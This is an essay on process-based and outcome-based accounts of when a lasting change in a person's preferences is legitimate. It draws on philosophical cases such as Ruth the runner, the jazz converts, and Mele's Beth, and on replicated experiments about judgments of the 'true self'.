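# Process-based and outcome-based accounts of legitimate preference change

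## What it means to call a preference change legitimate

A preference change is a lasting change in what a person wants or values. Children outgrow their ambitions, converts take up new faiths, and patients come home from hospital caring about different things. Some of these changes look acceptable and others do not, and philosophers, economists and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have tried to explain the difference. On a process account, the legitimacy of a change depends on how it came about. On an outcome account, it depends on the resulting preference and its effect on people's welfare. A hybrid account combines a condition on the process with a condition on the outcome. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, offered little help with this question for most of its history because, as Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) point out in *Preference Change*, its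 practitioners assumed that preferences do not change.

### Preference change, belief change and mood

Suppose someone offers you one of two lottery tickets and you do not care which. Then you learn that the left-hand ticket will win. You now strongly prefer it, but only your beliefs have changed, since you wanted the money all along. Strohmaier and Messerli, who use this example, call the new preference derived. They call a preference fundamental when none of the person's other preferences, combined with her beliefs, justifies it. The hard questions about legitimacy concern changes in fundamental preferences.

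Information can cause a fundamental change too. In another of their examples, a sociable person receives a letter with news of a death and loses her taste for company. The news changed her preference without giving her a reason to dislike parties.

Moods are easier to set aside. According to psychological work surveyed in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), hunger and arousal make people more impatient and alter how they see risk. These effects generally fade with the state that produced them. The boundary between moods and preferences is blurry, though. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a liking or disliking, so a flash of irritation might count. Lasting changes matter more here because the person will go on living by them.

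Some economists doubt that fundamental preferences change at all. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that a heroin addict has the same tastes as everyone else, including a taste for a commodity they called euphoria, which costs the addict more and more to produce. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a real change in preferences is more plausible, because heroin acts on the nervous system, where preferences have their physical basis. They assume that preferences are states of mind, whereas many economists treat them as patterns in what people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this dispute in its entry on preferences. One can still ask how a pattern of choice arose, but it makes much more sense to speak of a person examining and endorsing her own preferences if they are states of mind.

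### Two pastimes, two routes

Ruth neither runs nor gambles. A friend tells her truthfully how running helps the heart and can harm the knees, she runs with him for two months, and she comes to love it. In another version, a hypnotist works on her without her knowledge, and she wakes up eager to run. In a third version, the activity is roulette, at stakes that will eventually cost her the house. The friend again tells her the truth, including the odds, and she plays for small sums until she comes to love it. In a fourth, the hypnotist gives her the desire to play roulette overnight, again without her knowledge.

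| | Honest information and trial | Covert hypnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth comes to love running** | Process account: acceptable. Outcome account: acceptable. | Process account: unacceptable. Outcome account: acceptable. |
| **Ruth comes to love ruinous gambling** | Process account: acceptable. Outcome account: unacceptable. | Process account: unacceptable. Outcome account: unacceptable. |

The example of the honest gambler must stipulate that Ruth loves the game and could walk away from it. If roulette has worn down her ability to stop, a process theorist can object to how the preference took hold and no longer has to accept the change. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case outside gambling, in which an AI system uses good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily and the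 person then develops an eating disorder.

### Tests of the process

The most familiar test is responsiveness to reasons. A change passes if it came about through considerations that the person could weigh. El-Sayed and colleagues use this idea to define rational persuasion as working through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. They also borrow the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between manipulation that bypasses reason, by operating outside the person's awareness and evaluation, and manipulation that counters reason, by stirring up an emotion or desire that she knows about and that pulls against her judgement. Covert hypnosis clearly bypasses reason, since Ruth's capacity to assess, accept or reject the new value played no part.

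The test needs a generous reading, though. Nobody comes to love running through argument, and Ruth's change came mostly from two months of running. It passes only if going for a run counts as a way of getting evidence about running. But the letter about the death shows that the test shouldn't be read so loosely that any change that starts with true information passes.

Another test rules out hidden influence. Franklin and colleagues report a version from the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that someone unaware of the process behind her preference cannot correctly understand why she has it, and that this interferes with her autonomy. The test rules out subliminal devices, manipulation and induced addiction, but allows learning and deliberate work on one's own character. However, it misses bad influence that is open, such as a fitness coach shaming a client about her body to her face. It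 would also seem to exclude much of ordinary upbringing, since few adults could reconstruct where their tastes came from.

In her essay series *The Value Change Problem*, AI safety researcher Nora Ammann treats self-determination as central to legitimacy, meaning how far the person steered the change and whether she could slow, halt or redirect it along the way. Ammann offers this as a starting point and allows for grey areas and degrees of legitimacy. A six-month sea voyage is one such grey area, because a sailor who signs on cannot turn the ship around in week three, yet it would be odd to call the love of the sea he brings home illegitimate.

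The sailor did agree to go, which suggests prior consent as a test of legitimacy. People often consent to attempts to change them; El-Sayed and colleagues mention the demand for persuasive techniques in coaching and weight management. But people consent only to what they foresee. A patient who agrees to a drug for its usual effects has not agreed to a rare change of character. Someone can also consent to each step of a change without consenting to the whole. Imagine a course of pills, each of which makes Ruth slightly fonder of gambling and slightly keener on the next pill. She consents to each pill as she takes it, though at the start she would have refused the whole course.

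These tests can give conflicting results. If Ruth books the hypnotist herself, knowing exactly what he will do, the change passes the tests of consent and openness but fails the test of responsiveness to reasons. So "a good process" is not yet a single standard, and a process theorist has to choose among the tests or explain how they combine.

### Tests of the outcome

Outcome theorists also face an awkward choice. If a person is better off when she gets more of what she prefers, they must decide whether to judge Ruth's gambling life by her old preferences, under which it is a disaster, or by her new ones, under which it is what she wants most.

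Judging a preference change only by the old preferences gives them authority they often do not deserve. Kanwal and Tran point to smoking and addiction, where doctors treat existing preferences as something to change, and to feminist scholarship on preferences that people form under inequality. Judging only by the new preferences is worse, because a sufficiently thorough hypnotist could then never do harm. He would also have instilled the preferences used to judge his work. Even the popular test that an influence should leave people better off "as judged by themselves" does not specify whether they should judge by their old or new preferences.

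One could count both. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who has a person choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. He devised it for making decisions, but it carries over to judging a change after the fact. Say that old Ruth rates the gambling life at −5 compared with a life without it, and new Ruth rates it at +6. With a weight of 0.6 on the old self and 0.4 on the new, the total is

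0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 6 = −0.6,

and the change was for the worse. Swap the weights and the total is +1.6. Everything therefore hangs on the weights, which Pettigrew ties to how closely connected the selves are. The sum also requires both selves' ratings to sit on a common scale, and Yoaav Isaacs has objected that ordinary utility numbers do not provide one.

One way around the conflict between old and new preferences is to judge the change by happiness. Strohmaier and Messerli borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between decision utility, the weight a person gives an outcome when choosing, and experienced utility, how the outcome feels. If Ruth badly wants to play roulette but is miserable at the table most nights, a happiness test counts her misery rather than her desire. An objective list goes further by including goods such as health, friendship and knowledge, which benefit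 a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

Harm to others is a separate consideration. If Ruth loses the house, her children lose their home, and this counts against her new preference even if she does very well by every other test. Harm to the person herself is often hard to predict from the content of a preference alone. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, counting calories leads one person to a healthy weight and harms another who was already underweight.

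### Three questions under one word

Someone who calls a preference change illegitimate may mean that the influence was wrongful, that others should not defer to the resulting preference, or that the person is not better off.

The hypnotist wronged Ruth, the hypnotised runner, but she is also healthier than before. A process theorist who calls the change illegitimate and an outcome theorist who calls it fine can both be right, because the first is judging what the hypnotist did and the second is judging how Ruth fared. El-Sayed and colleagues separate process harms from outcome harms for this reason. In their scheme, manipulation always involves a process harm, to the person's autonomy or to the integrity of her thinking, while rational persuasion involves none. Either may or may not lead to a harmful outcome.

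The two accounts do give incompatible advice about deference. Suppose Ruth, who has taken up gambling, asks her brother to help her sell the house and bet the money on roulette. If he thinks like an outcome theorist, he will refuse, whether a hypnotist or an honest friend introduced her to the game. If he thinks like a process theorist, he has reason to refuse if it was the hypnotist, but to respect her decision if it was the friend, however much he dislikes it. He can respect her decision and still decline to drive her to the casino.

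The hypnotised runner is a difficult case for a strict process theorist. She wants a lift to a race, and almost anyone would give her one. Even someone who thinks the hypnotist should be prosecuted may find it harsh to say that her wish has no claim on anybody because of its history. It looks as though the history of a preference can determine whether somebody did wrong without determining how to treat the person who now has it.

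Some preference changes involve no wrongdoer. Puberty changes what people want, and brain damage can too, without anyone having influenced them. We can still ask whether to defer to the new preferences and whether the change is good for the person.

### Ammann's argument about the missing standard

Ammann applies the word "legitimate" only to the process of preference change, a usage she takes from political philosophy, where legitimacy concerns the procedural properties of institutions. An election can be legitimate even if it produces a bad government. She wants AI systems to avoid causing illegitimate changes in people's values without blocking legitimate ones, so freezing everyone's values in place would also be a failure.

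Her reason for setting outcomes aside is roughly that the natural standard for judging whether a change had a good result is the person's own values, and the change has altered those values. Old Ruth thinks that new Ruth has ruined her life, while new Ruth thinks that old Ruth was missing out, and it is unclear what standpoint anyone could use to decide between them. People can still assess how the change came about, and they can object to the hypnotist without first deciding whether roulette is worthwhile. Ammann says only that the question of whether a value change is good or bad as such is confusing and "maybe confused", which is more cautious than concluding that only the procedure can be assessed.

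That conclusion goes too far for most real changes, because most of them are partial. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values. Ruth's new passion may leave nearly all of these unchanged. She probably still wants her children to have a home and still minds lying to her sister. She held these preferences before the change too, and the gambling is wrong by their standard. The argument also doesn't apply to harm to others, at least where nobody has tampered with those people's values. It has real force when a change reaches the deepest layers and the person keeps few of her earlier preferences.

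An objective theory of the good avoids this problem even there. If health and close relationships are good for people whatever they want, the standard stays the same when Ruth's values change. But supporters of such a theory have to explain why each item belongs on the list of goods and why it should apply to someone who doesn't care about it. The list may also settle too few cases. Strohmaier and Messerli, drawing on Pettigrew, doubt that there is an objective fact about whether studying business is more valuable than studying art. A theory might imply that ruinous gambling is bad for people without implying anything about whether a painter is better or worse off after becoming a contented accountant.

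### What makes a process good?

Process theorists also need a standard, and Ammann's difficulty can recur for them because a person's views about how preferences should form can change along with her other values. A convert may approve of the methods that converted her, and Ruth, once hypnotised, may come to think hypnosis is an excellent way to take up a sport.

Franklin and colleagues call attitudes of this kind preference-change preferences, meaning preferences about how one's preferences form. Many writers identify a person's real interests with the preferences she would have after calm reflection, with full information, no pressure and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues also object that these conditions already express a preference about which preferences should count. Some people feel that heated and emotional moments reveal what they truly want, and that calm conditions would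 distort it.

A process theorist has to explain where the standard for a good process comes from. If it comes from the person, the theorist must say whether to use Ruth's standard from before the hypnosis or from after it. If it comes from outside, for example from a principle that respect for people requires offering them reasons, it needs the same kind of defence as an objective list of goods. If good processes are simply those that tend to produce good preferences, the process theorist is relying on the outcome theorist's standard.

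El-Sayed and colleagues give a practical reason, among others, for concentrating on process, which is that people agree more readily that manipulation is harmful than they agree about which outcomes are. This is plausible for clear cases. But they concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a coach who presents a client with the scientific evidence for exercise while shaming her about her body. If Ruth had come to love running that way, agreement that manipulation is harmful would not tell anyone how to classify her change. The process account is therefore no more neutral than the outcome-based account, although people may agree more often when they apply it.

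### Process as evidence and process as valuable in itself

People can care about the process behind a preference change for different reasons. Some think a bad process is bad in itself, while others think it is a warning sign that the resulting preference will turn out badly.

El-Sayed and colleagues, following the philosopher Robert Noggle, report the common view that manipulation is a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against an act in itself, even when other considerations outweigh it. They also argue that process harms are likely to cause outcome harms, because exploiting someone's biases limits her ability to make a well-informed choice and so makes her more likely to choose something that is not best for her.

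The difference shows once the results are in. Let *G* stand for "the new preference is good for Ruth" and *H* for "covert hypnosis produced it". On the evidential view,

P(*G* | *H*) < P(*G* | honest trial).

Now let ten years pass, and let *W* be a complete record of how running has affected Ruth's life. If hypnosis mattered only as a sign of how things would go, it has nothing to add to the record:

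P(*G* | *H*, *W*) = P(*G* | *W*).

If the record is good, the evidential objection to the change no longer applies. Someone who thinks process matters in itself can still object that the hypnotist was wrong to do what he did, however fit and cheerful Ruth is now. Before the change, when nobody knows how it will turn out, the two views usually give the same advice.

The strength of the evidence depends on who is doing the influencing as well as on the method. Franklin and colleagues observe that commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what a user sees next, optimize for clicks, purchases and time on the platform, and a preference formed to serve someone else's revenue is unlikely to be good for the person who ends up with it. A preference instilled by a kindly hypnotist with decades of healthy clients would be much more likely to benefit the person, so on the purely evidential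 view the case against him would be correspondingly weak. Honest processes are fallible evidence too. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal, and who cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

An outcome theorist can also take account of process by counting autonomy among the goods. El-Sayed and colleagues include harm to autonomy in their map of harms, alongside economic, physical and psychological harm. On this view, hypnotised Ruth has lost something of value, and that loss counts in the overall assessment of how she has fared, though enough extra health could make up for it. This brings the outcome theorist quite close to someone who regards manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, except that the outcome theorist weighs Ruth's loss rather than the hypnotist's conduct.

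Recent proposals tend to mix different kinds of condition. Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, reflectively endorsed, epistemically grounded, bounded against manipulation and empowering under uncertainty. Protection against manipulation is a condition on the process, while reflective endorsement is a judgement the person makes afterwards, with whatever values she then has. Ruth, who was hypnotised, could think about her running for years and approve of it each time. She would fully satisfy the endorsement condition but still fail the one against manipulation.

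## The same values acquired in different ways

Ammann describes three people who all come to love jazz. Because the result is the same, it is easier to see how much the process matters.

Daniel (her post also calls him David) fell asleep at a jazz concert but suspected he was missing something. He spent several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually came to hear what his jazz-loving friend heard. Elsa joined a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make every member love it. Finley had no view about jazz until a recommender system kept showing Finley videos about its joys. Within weeks Finley was going to jazz concerts and reading books about it.

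Ammann expects most people to find Daniel's change unproblematic and Elsa's objectionable. Both now love jazz, so the objection to Elsa's change cannot be to loving jazz. Elsa presumably also lost money and friends to the cult, and a fair comparison has to set those losses aside. But even if a taste for jazz were all she took from the cult, something would still seem wrong with how she acquired it.

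Ammann's explanation is self-determination, which includes the ability to correct course. Daniel could have stopped after any concert. Elsa may have freely chosen to attend her first few meetings, but the cult's methods then exploited her psychology and undermined her control over what happened next. Ammann classes Finley's case as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not start with an inkling that jazz was worth the effort (what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason). The platform was also serving its owner's commercial interests, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing.

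These worries about Finley do not all concern self-determination. The missing inkling can't matter much, since many people get their taste in music from a flatmate's record collection. The worry about the commercial motive is about the company. If a jazz-loving aunt had sent the same videos in the same order, Finley would have had as much control, and that worry would disappear. Only the compulsive viewing bears directly on whether Finley could have stopped. Either legitimacy depends on more than self-determination, or the company's motive matters only as evidence of what the videos were likely to do.

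Ammann wants to test this provisional account on parenting and education. As it stands, the account is demanding enough to forbid pressing a button that made everyone on Earth peaceful overnight, because nobody would have steered the change or been able to halt it.

### Ann, Beth and the dean

Philosophers of autonomy and moral responsibility have long argued about a more extreme pair of cases. Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* retells a story devised by Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosophy professor who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons refined over years of careful reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann, and they conclude that it is her hierarchy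 of values. Brainwashers then instil the same hierarchy in Beth and remove every value that competes with it. When Beth examines her new values, she embraces them wholeheartedly.

On a structural view, whether a value is a person's own depends only on its present place in her psychology. Ann and Beth now match in the relevant respects, so if Ann's devotion to work is her own, so is Beth's. On a historical view, it also matters how each of them acquired that devotion, so it can be one woman's own and not the other's. Mele calls the structural view internalism and the historical view externalism.

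According to Mele, the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for control over her mental life. Weimer (2009) explains in *Beyond History* that Mele treats a value as compelled if, among other things, a person acquired it in a way that bypassed these capacities and is now practically unable to shed it as a result. The capacities include assessing and revising one's values rationally and identifying with values after informed reflection. A person is practically unable to shed a value if doing so would require conditions that they cannot bring about and that will not arise on their own. Beth had no chance to use her capacities during the brainwashing, and she now has no competing value that would lead her to question the long hours.

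On this account, bypassing alone does not make a preference change illegitimate. If Beth could give up her new devotion just by thinking it over, keeping it would start to look like her own doing.

A person can also lose control over a desire after acquiring it autonomously. Weimer discusses another of Mele's characters, an addiction specialist called Alice, who decides after careful reflection to make herself addicted to heroin so that she can experience addiction directly. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to get rid of the desire, but by then she can't. Mele argues that she developed the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously. Daniel would be in the same position if jazz began to ruin his life and he could not stop listening. So a process account that requires control has to specify whether the person needs it only during the change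 or afterwards too.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, restates a condition that he has defended for years on the strength of such stories. It concerns actions. A person does not act freely, and is not morally responsible for what he does, if all four of these clauses are true:

1. For years, until manipulators got hold of him, his values ruled out his even wanting to do that kind of thing.
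2. He was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed his values and made the action attractive to him.
4. Because of the transformation, either he cannot bring himself to do otherwise, or he can do so only by drawing on implanted values that are radically unlike the ones he lost.

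The inability in the last clause is the kind Martin Luther claimed when he said he could do no other. Nothing physically restrains the person, but his values rule out the alternative.

The condition best fits another victim, an exceptionally nice woman who worked hard to become nice before manipulators gave her the values of a ruthless killer overnight. Cyr takes it to cover Beth as well, although the first clause fits her poorly, since a professor who values her evenings has surely wanted to stay late once or twice. It does not cover Elsa if the cult changed her gradually, because the third clause requires a sudden change. Someone who does not meet the condition may still lack responsibility for another reason. Mele offers the condition to show that history sometimes matters, and leaves open what else matters.

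### Can Beth be to blame?

Harry Frankfurt, the best-known defender of a structural view, denied that history matters in this way. In passages that Mele quotes, he argued that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it is reasonably well integrated with the rest of her psychology, then how she came to have it makes no difference to her moral responsibility. Beth is wholeheartedly behind her work, so on Frankfurt's view she is as responsible as Ann for what she does out of devotion to it.

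Talbert (2009) reaches much the same conclusion in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*. Following P. F. Strawson, he takes blame to be a reaction to the ill will or disregard people show in their actions. Suppose the brainwashed Beth, hungry for success, deliberately injures Ann to set back Ann's research, having considered Ann's interests and decided that they count for less than her own career. Talbert argues that telling Ann not to blame Beth amounts to asking her to treat the injury as an accident or a mauling by a wild animal.

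Talbert does excuse some victims of manipulation. In the film *The Manchurian Candidate*, scientists make soldiers say and do things by bypassing their desires and values, so the soldiers' behaviour does not show what they care about. The same is true of someone with an implanted urge that is overwhelmingly strong but that she sees no reason to act on. Beth is different because she acts for reasons, and her new values explain her actions as values normally do.

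He also asks when Beth becomes responsible, if she is not responsible on the morning after the brainwashing. It is hard to believe that she could go ten years without doing anything that deserves praise or blame. But any later scrutiny of her values will rely on a mind that the brainwashers have already shaped. In an extended version of the case by Mele, which Cyr reports, the brainwashers leave alone what Beth has always valued most, and after a year of hard philosophical work she embraces her new values as part of a package that supports it. Cyr asks why she could not have embraced them immediately.

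Cyr prefers a position in between. On his view, a person's history can reduce her responsibility for an action but cannot remove it. Beth is responsible for working late, but less so than Ann, because Beth's present character is mostly a matter of luck, which gives her less control over the actions that result from it. Her responsibility grows again as she reflects on her values and reshapes them. To support the idea that responsibility comes in degrees, Cyr borrows Mele's example of Carl, a dieter. A prankster flashes a subliminal message that gives Carl a medium-strength urge for a snack. Carl usually resists such urges, and Mele thinks it plausible that he is responsible for giving in to this one. One can imagine a long series of increasingly strong influences between Carl's case and something like Beth's brainwashing, and it would be odd if responsibility dropped from full to zero at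 some point in the series. Finley's videos would presumably belong somewhere in it.

All of these arguments are about responsibility for actions, not about whether a change in values was legitimate. Talbert, for example, thinks that Beth can be blameworthy for what she does with her implanted values, and also that the dean flagrantly disregarded her rights. If a stroke had left her in the same condition, nobody would have wronged her, but she would be just as much to blame for injuring Ann. Someone can therefore accept both a structural view of blame and a strict process account of how people may influence one another.

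The analysis of ownership does carry over, and it bears mainly on deference. Suppose Beth's husband finds out about the brainwashing, and Beth wants to give up their evenings together to work. If the historical view is right, he has some reason to doubt that this wish has the authority her wishes used to have. If Talbert is right, he is dealing with the only evaluative perspective Beth has, and he would be wrong to call it someone else's. Talbert adds that it is difficult to say exactly what Beth lost, because she is pleased with who she is and does not want to be different. But the dean paid to have her brainwashed into being pleased, so her being pleased seems a poor measure of her loss.

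### Would she have resisted?

John Christman proposed a historical test of autonomy that depends largely on the person's own judgment. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes his conditions. Someone is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be influenced by factors that inhibit self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

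The phrase "had she attended" makes the test less strict than a ban on hidden influence. People can pass without having noticed their tastes forming, as long as they would not have minded if they had noticed. Daniel passes easily. Finley's case is unclear because it depends on how Finley would have felt on noticing what the platform was doing. Ruth, who in one version of her story booked the hypnotist herself, has a good chance of passing, but the old Beth would have been horrified.

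But the outcome depends on whether Beth judges the process by her old values or her new ones. Suppose the brainwashers had needed twenty sessions, and Beth had been watching closely the whole time. By the eleventh, she might be judging their work partly by values they had given her in the first ten, and her resistance could fade without any loss of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the general problem that a manipulated or oppressed person's reflective judgements about herself may be as tainted as her everyday desires. Checking those judgements against higher-level ones only starts a regress. Weimer points out that manipulators can succeed without weakening their victim's capacity for self-criticism, by making the new values so central that she uses them to evaluate everything else in her life and seldom thinks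 to question them.

Christman later revised the test. According to Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, the 2009 version requires that a person would not be alienated from a value after sustained reflection on it, free of distorting factors and in light of an adequate account of how she came by it. Being alienated here means feeling and judging that the value has no place in an acceptable story of her life.

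This rules out the hypnotised runner, who would be appalled to learn how she took up her sport. Beth is a harder case. She might hear the whole story about the dean and conclude that he had done her a favour, because, as Weimer objects, her response depends on her present psychology. Christman could reply that implanted values are themselves a distorting factor. But he would then need an independent account of which histories distort judgement, and that account, more than the person's own response, would determine which changes are legitimate.

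Quante also objects that Christman sometimes means alienation and sometimes deep alienation. If only deep alienation counts, the test disqualifies almost nobody with an intact sense of self, but if any alienation counts, it disqualifies people with ordinary mixed feelings, such as a man who can't leave dishes in the sink overnight and slightly resents his mother for it.

The obvious repair is to judge the change by Beth's earlier values, since she knew what she valued and nobody had tampered with her yet. This works well for adults with settled values, at least for deciding whether the dean wronged her. As a general test of legitimacy, it would rule out any change that a person's earlier values opposed, and it can't be applied to a child who has no earlier values.

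### Do people judge the process by its result?

The example of the nice woman whom manipulators turn into a killer is persuasive, perhaps partly because she kills someone. Mele also describes Phil, who has believed for years, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Phil is kind, gives to charity and helps his neighbours. One night, brain surgery gives him the opposite belief without drawing on his experience. The next morning he spends several hours building a house for Habitat for Humanity, as he often does at weekends, but this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that most readers could be brought to feel that Phil is not responsible for his good deed.

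In both stories, someone alters a person's mind overnight, bypassing the person's judgement. One person becomes a murderer and the other becomes a volunteer, so people who think they object to the process may actually object to the result.

The two stories differ in other ways, however. The surgery changed one of Phil's beliefs but not his character, and he would have gone to the building site without it. The woman lost her whole system of values and would never have killed anyone without the manipulation. A fair comparison would need someone who was changed as thoroughly as the woman, but for the better.

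Mele discusses two children who come closer to this, a nice little boy named Mickey and a rascal named Mike. While Mike sleeps, manipulators replace his values with nice ones, and the next day he is kind to a playmate. Mele is strongly disinclined to hold Mike responsible for the kindness, because the implanted values are so far from his old ones and because he would have had no chance of behaving kindly without them. In another version, Mickey receives the rascal's values, and Mele finds it unfair to blame him for the unkind thing he then does. Cyr similarly thinks that a despicable man made good by a sudden religious conversion deserves less credit for a good deed than someone who had built up the same character over time. Neither philosopher judges by the outcome alone, but both have theories to defend, and their readers may be less consistent.

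In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported three experiments on how people judge the "true self", the part of a person they regard as who he or she really is. In the first, participants considered people who had changed morally for the better or for the worse, and were more likely to think the improvements reflected the true self. In the second, what counted as an improvement depended on the participant's politics, and participants were more inclined to see the true self in changes that agreed with their own political views.

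Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated these two experiments, combining them in one data collection and showing them in random order. According to PCI RR, the peer-review platform that assessed the study, none of the data existed until after reviewers had accepted the plan in principle. The first finding held up, with a smaller effect. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives the figures for the version in which participants had to choose between options:

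| | Effect size (partial eta squared) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 2014 | 0.39 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| Replication, 2025 | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.23 |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in people's answers that is associated with the direction of the change, after excluding variation due to the other factors in the analysis. The replication's figure is about half the original's but still well above zero.

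Lee and Feldman added questions about perceived social norms and also included morally neutral changes. Attributions to the true self correlated weakly with perceived norms. Most of the correlations were between 0.07 and 0.21 in the first study, and they ranged from 0.10 to 0.30 in the second. In their *Reply to decision letter #372*, they told reviewers that participants attributed neutral changes to the true self less than either good or bad ones.

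Participants in these experiments judged what belongs to a person's true self, not whether a manipulator had done wrong. Still, the historical view relies on intuitions about which values are a person's own. If people find a value more foreign to someone when they disapprove of it, they will be more willing to say that a killer's values are not really hers than that a saint's are not. The experiments are therefore a reason to distrust stories in which brainwashing leads to murder, at least as evidence about process.

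Neutral changes did not fall between the good and the bad ones, as they should have if only approval mattered. People seem to treat morality itself as close to the core of a person, whether someone changes for the better or the worse.

The jazz cases look better here because hardly anyone thinks that loving jazz is a virtue or a vice. Daniel, Elsa and Finley all end up loving it, so approval of jazz cannot explain why Elsa's route seems worse than Daniel's. The case of Ann and Beth is nearly as good, although academics may approve or disapprove of people who work twelve hours a day, seven days a week.

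### Requiring a good history or ruling out a bad one

If history matters, a theorist can require that a person have a certain kind of history, or only that she not have a certain kind. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, calls these positions positive and negative historicism. Mele's requirement is negative, since it is met as long as nobody has transformed the person in the way his four clauses describe. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a positive requirement. They hold that people become responsible for what they do partly by acquiring, in an appropriate way, a view of themselves as agents and as fair targets of praise and blame.

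Mele stops at the negative requirement because of an imaginary woman called Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and a robust ability to shed any of them. He thinks that if such a being is possible, she could hold her values autonomously from her first moment and be responsible for the first thing she did. Any positive requirement would rule this out because she has no past. Mele does not insist that Athena is possible, and on Donald Davidson's theory of mental content she would have no thoughts at first. But he sees little gain in a requirement that rules out her autonomy by definition.

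Athena's values have not changed, so there is no change whose legitimacy we could question. We still have to decide whether to defer to her values. If she said on her first day that she wanted to be a dentist, it would be strange to ignore her because she had no childhood.

The distinction also helps to sort the process tests for preference change. Ammann's self-determination is a positive requirement, because the person must have had a hand in steering the change, while a ban on bypassing is a negative one. The two requirements give different results when someone changes without trying to and without interference, like a woman who moves to the coast for work and finds ten years later that she could not live anywhere else. If the positive requirement makes her change illegitimate, it is too demanding. Ammann could answer that the woman was free to move away at any time, but that reply replaces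 active steering with the ability to correct course.

Matheson doubts that a theory of ownership needs history. In his example, Larry goes on stage hoping a hypnotist will cure his fear of clowns, but the hypnotist instead implants a few psychological states that will make him rob a bank the next day. Matheson agrees that Larry is not responsible for the robbery, but he thinks this is because the implanted states fit poorly with the rest of Larry's mind. On his account, a person owns a mental state only if it belongs to, or partly rests on, a coherent set of mental states. The set is coherent enough if an ideal narrator with access to everything in the person's mind could tell an intelligible story connecting her action with her memories, motives and plans.

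This is attractive for small intrusions like Garibaldi's but less reassuring for large ones, because manipulators who replace more of a person's mind can make the result more coherent. If Beth still remembers defending her free evenings, the narrator's story may have a gap on the night of the brainwashing. A more careful team could fill that gap with false memories, and she would then do better on a test of coherence even though the dean would have done something worse.

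### Upbringing

Every process account has difficulty explaining how the values people acquire as children can be legitimate. A person can choose values by reasoning only if she already has some values to reason from, so she can't have chosen her first values that way.

Talbert makes the point with Chuck, another of Mele's characters. As a boy, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but sometimes felt guilty about it. He deliberately set out to get rid of the guilt, succeeded, and grew up to enjoy killing people. Chuck shaped his own character as much as anyone does. But only someone who already found such a life appealing would have made that choice, and Chuck did not choose to find it appealing. Talbert concludes that a historical theorist who asks where a person's values came from has no good reason to stop asking at any particular point. Mele accepts part of this. He says that real children go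 from being responsible for nothing to being responsible for something, so people can sometimes be responsible without already being responsible for any part of the condition they act from.

The same reasoning applies to legitimacy. If a change were legitimate only when the person steered it from the start, no parent could legitimately teach a two-year-old to share. A ban on bypassing a person's capacity to assess values avoids this result, because a newborn has hardly any such capacity to bypass. But the ban then also allows parents to raise a toddler to be cruel, if they start early enough.

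Mele's discussion of Mickey suggests a way to tighten the rule against bypassing a person's control over his values. Before a child is responsible for anything, he has usually learned from some of the consequences of his behaviour and adjusted it, so he has had a little control over what he values. Manipulators who rewrite his values overnight override that control. A parent's duty not to bypass the child's control would then increase as the child grows up. A parent could take a toddler to church without giving reasons, but would have to give them when persuading a fifteen-year-old to keep the family's faith.

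Cyr does not think that this small amount of control affects responsibility. He imagines two boys, Tony and Anton, with the same capacities and the same values. Tony acquired his values in the ordinary way, while manipulators have just given Anton his. Since neither boy is responsible for having those values, Cyr finds it intuitive that if Tony is responsible for acting on them, Anton is too, though he expects historicists to disagree. Legitimacy is much easier to judge here than responsibility. The change in Anton's values was illegitimate because somebody interfered with his mind, even if he behaves better as a result.

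The remaining case is that of parents who teach cruelty by ordinary means. Michael McKenna, whose proposal Mele discusses, suggests that it does not matter how young children acquire their first values, but it does matter what those values are, because some are so objectionable that they impair the child's moral agency. This is a condition on the outcome, and it covers young children, to whom process conditions are hardest to apply.

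Cyr quotes Joel Feinberg's description of a child's part in shaping herself as "a process of continuous growth". A process theorist might prefer to judge an upbringing by whether the child ends up able to examine what her parents taught her. A devout family that welcomes questions can meet this standard, while a secular family that punishes them can fail it. The standard does not favour any particular values, so it keeps some of the neutrality that draws people to process accounts. But applying it still means judging the upbringing partly by its result, the sort of person the child has become.

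## Preferences adapted to deprivation
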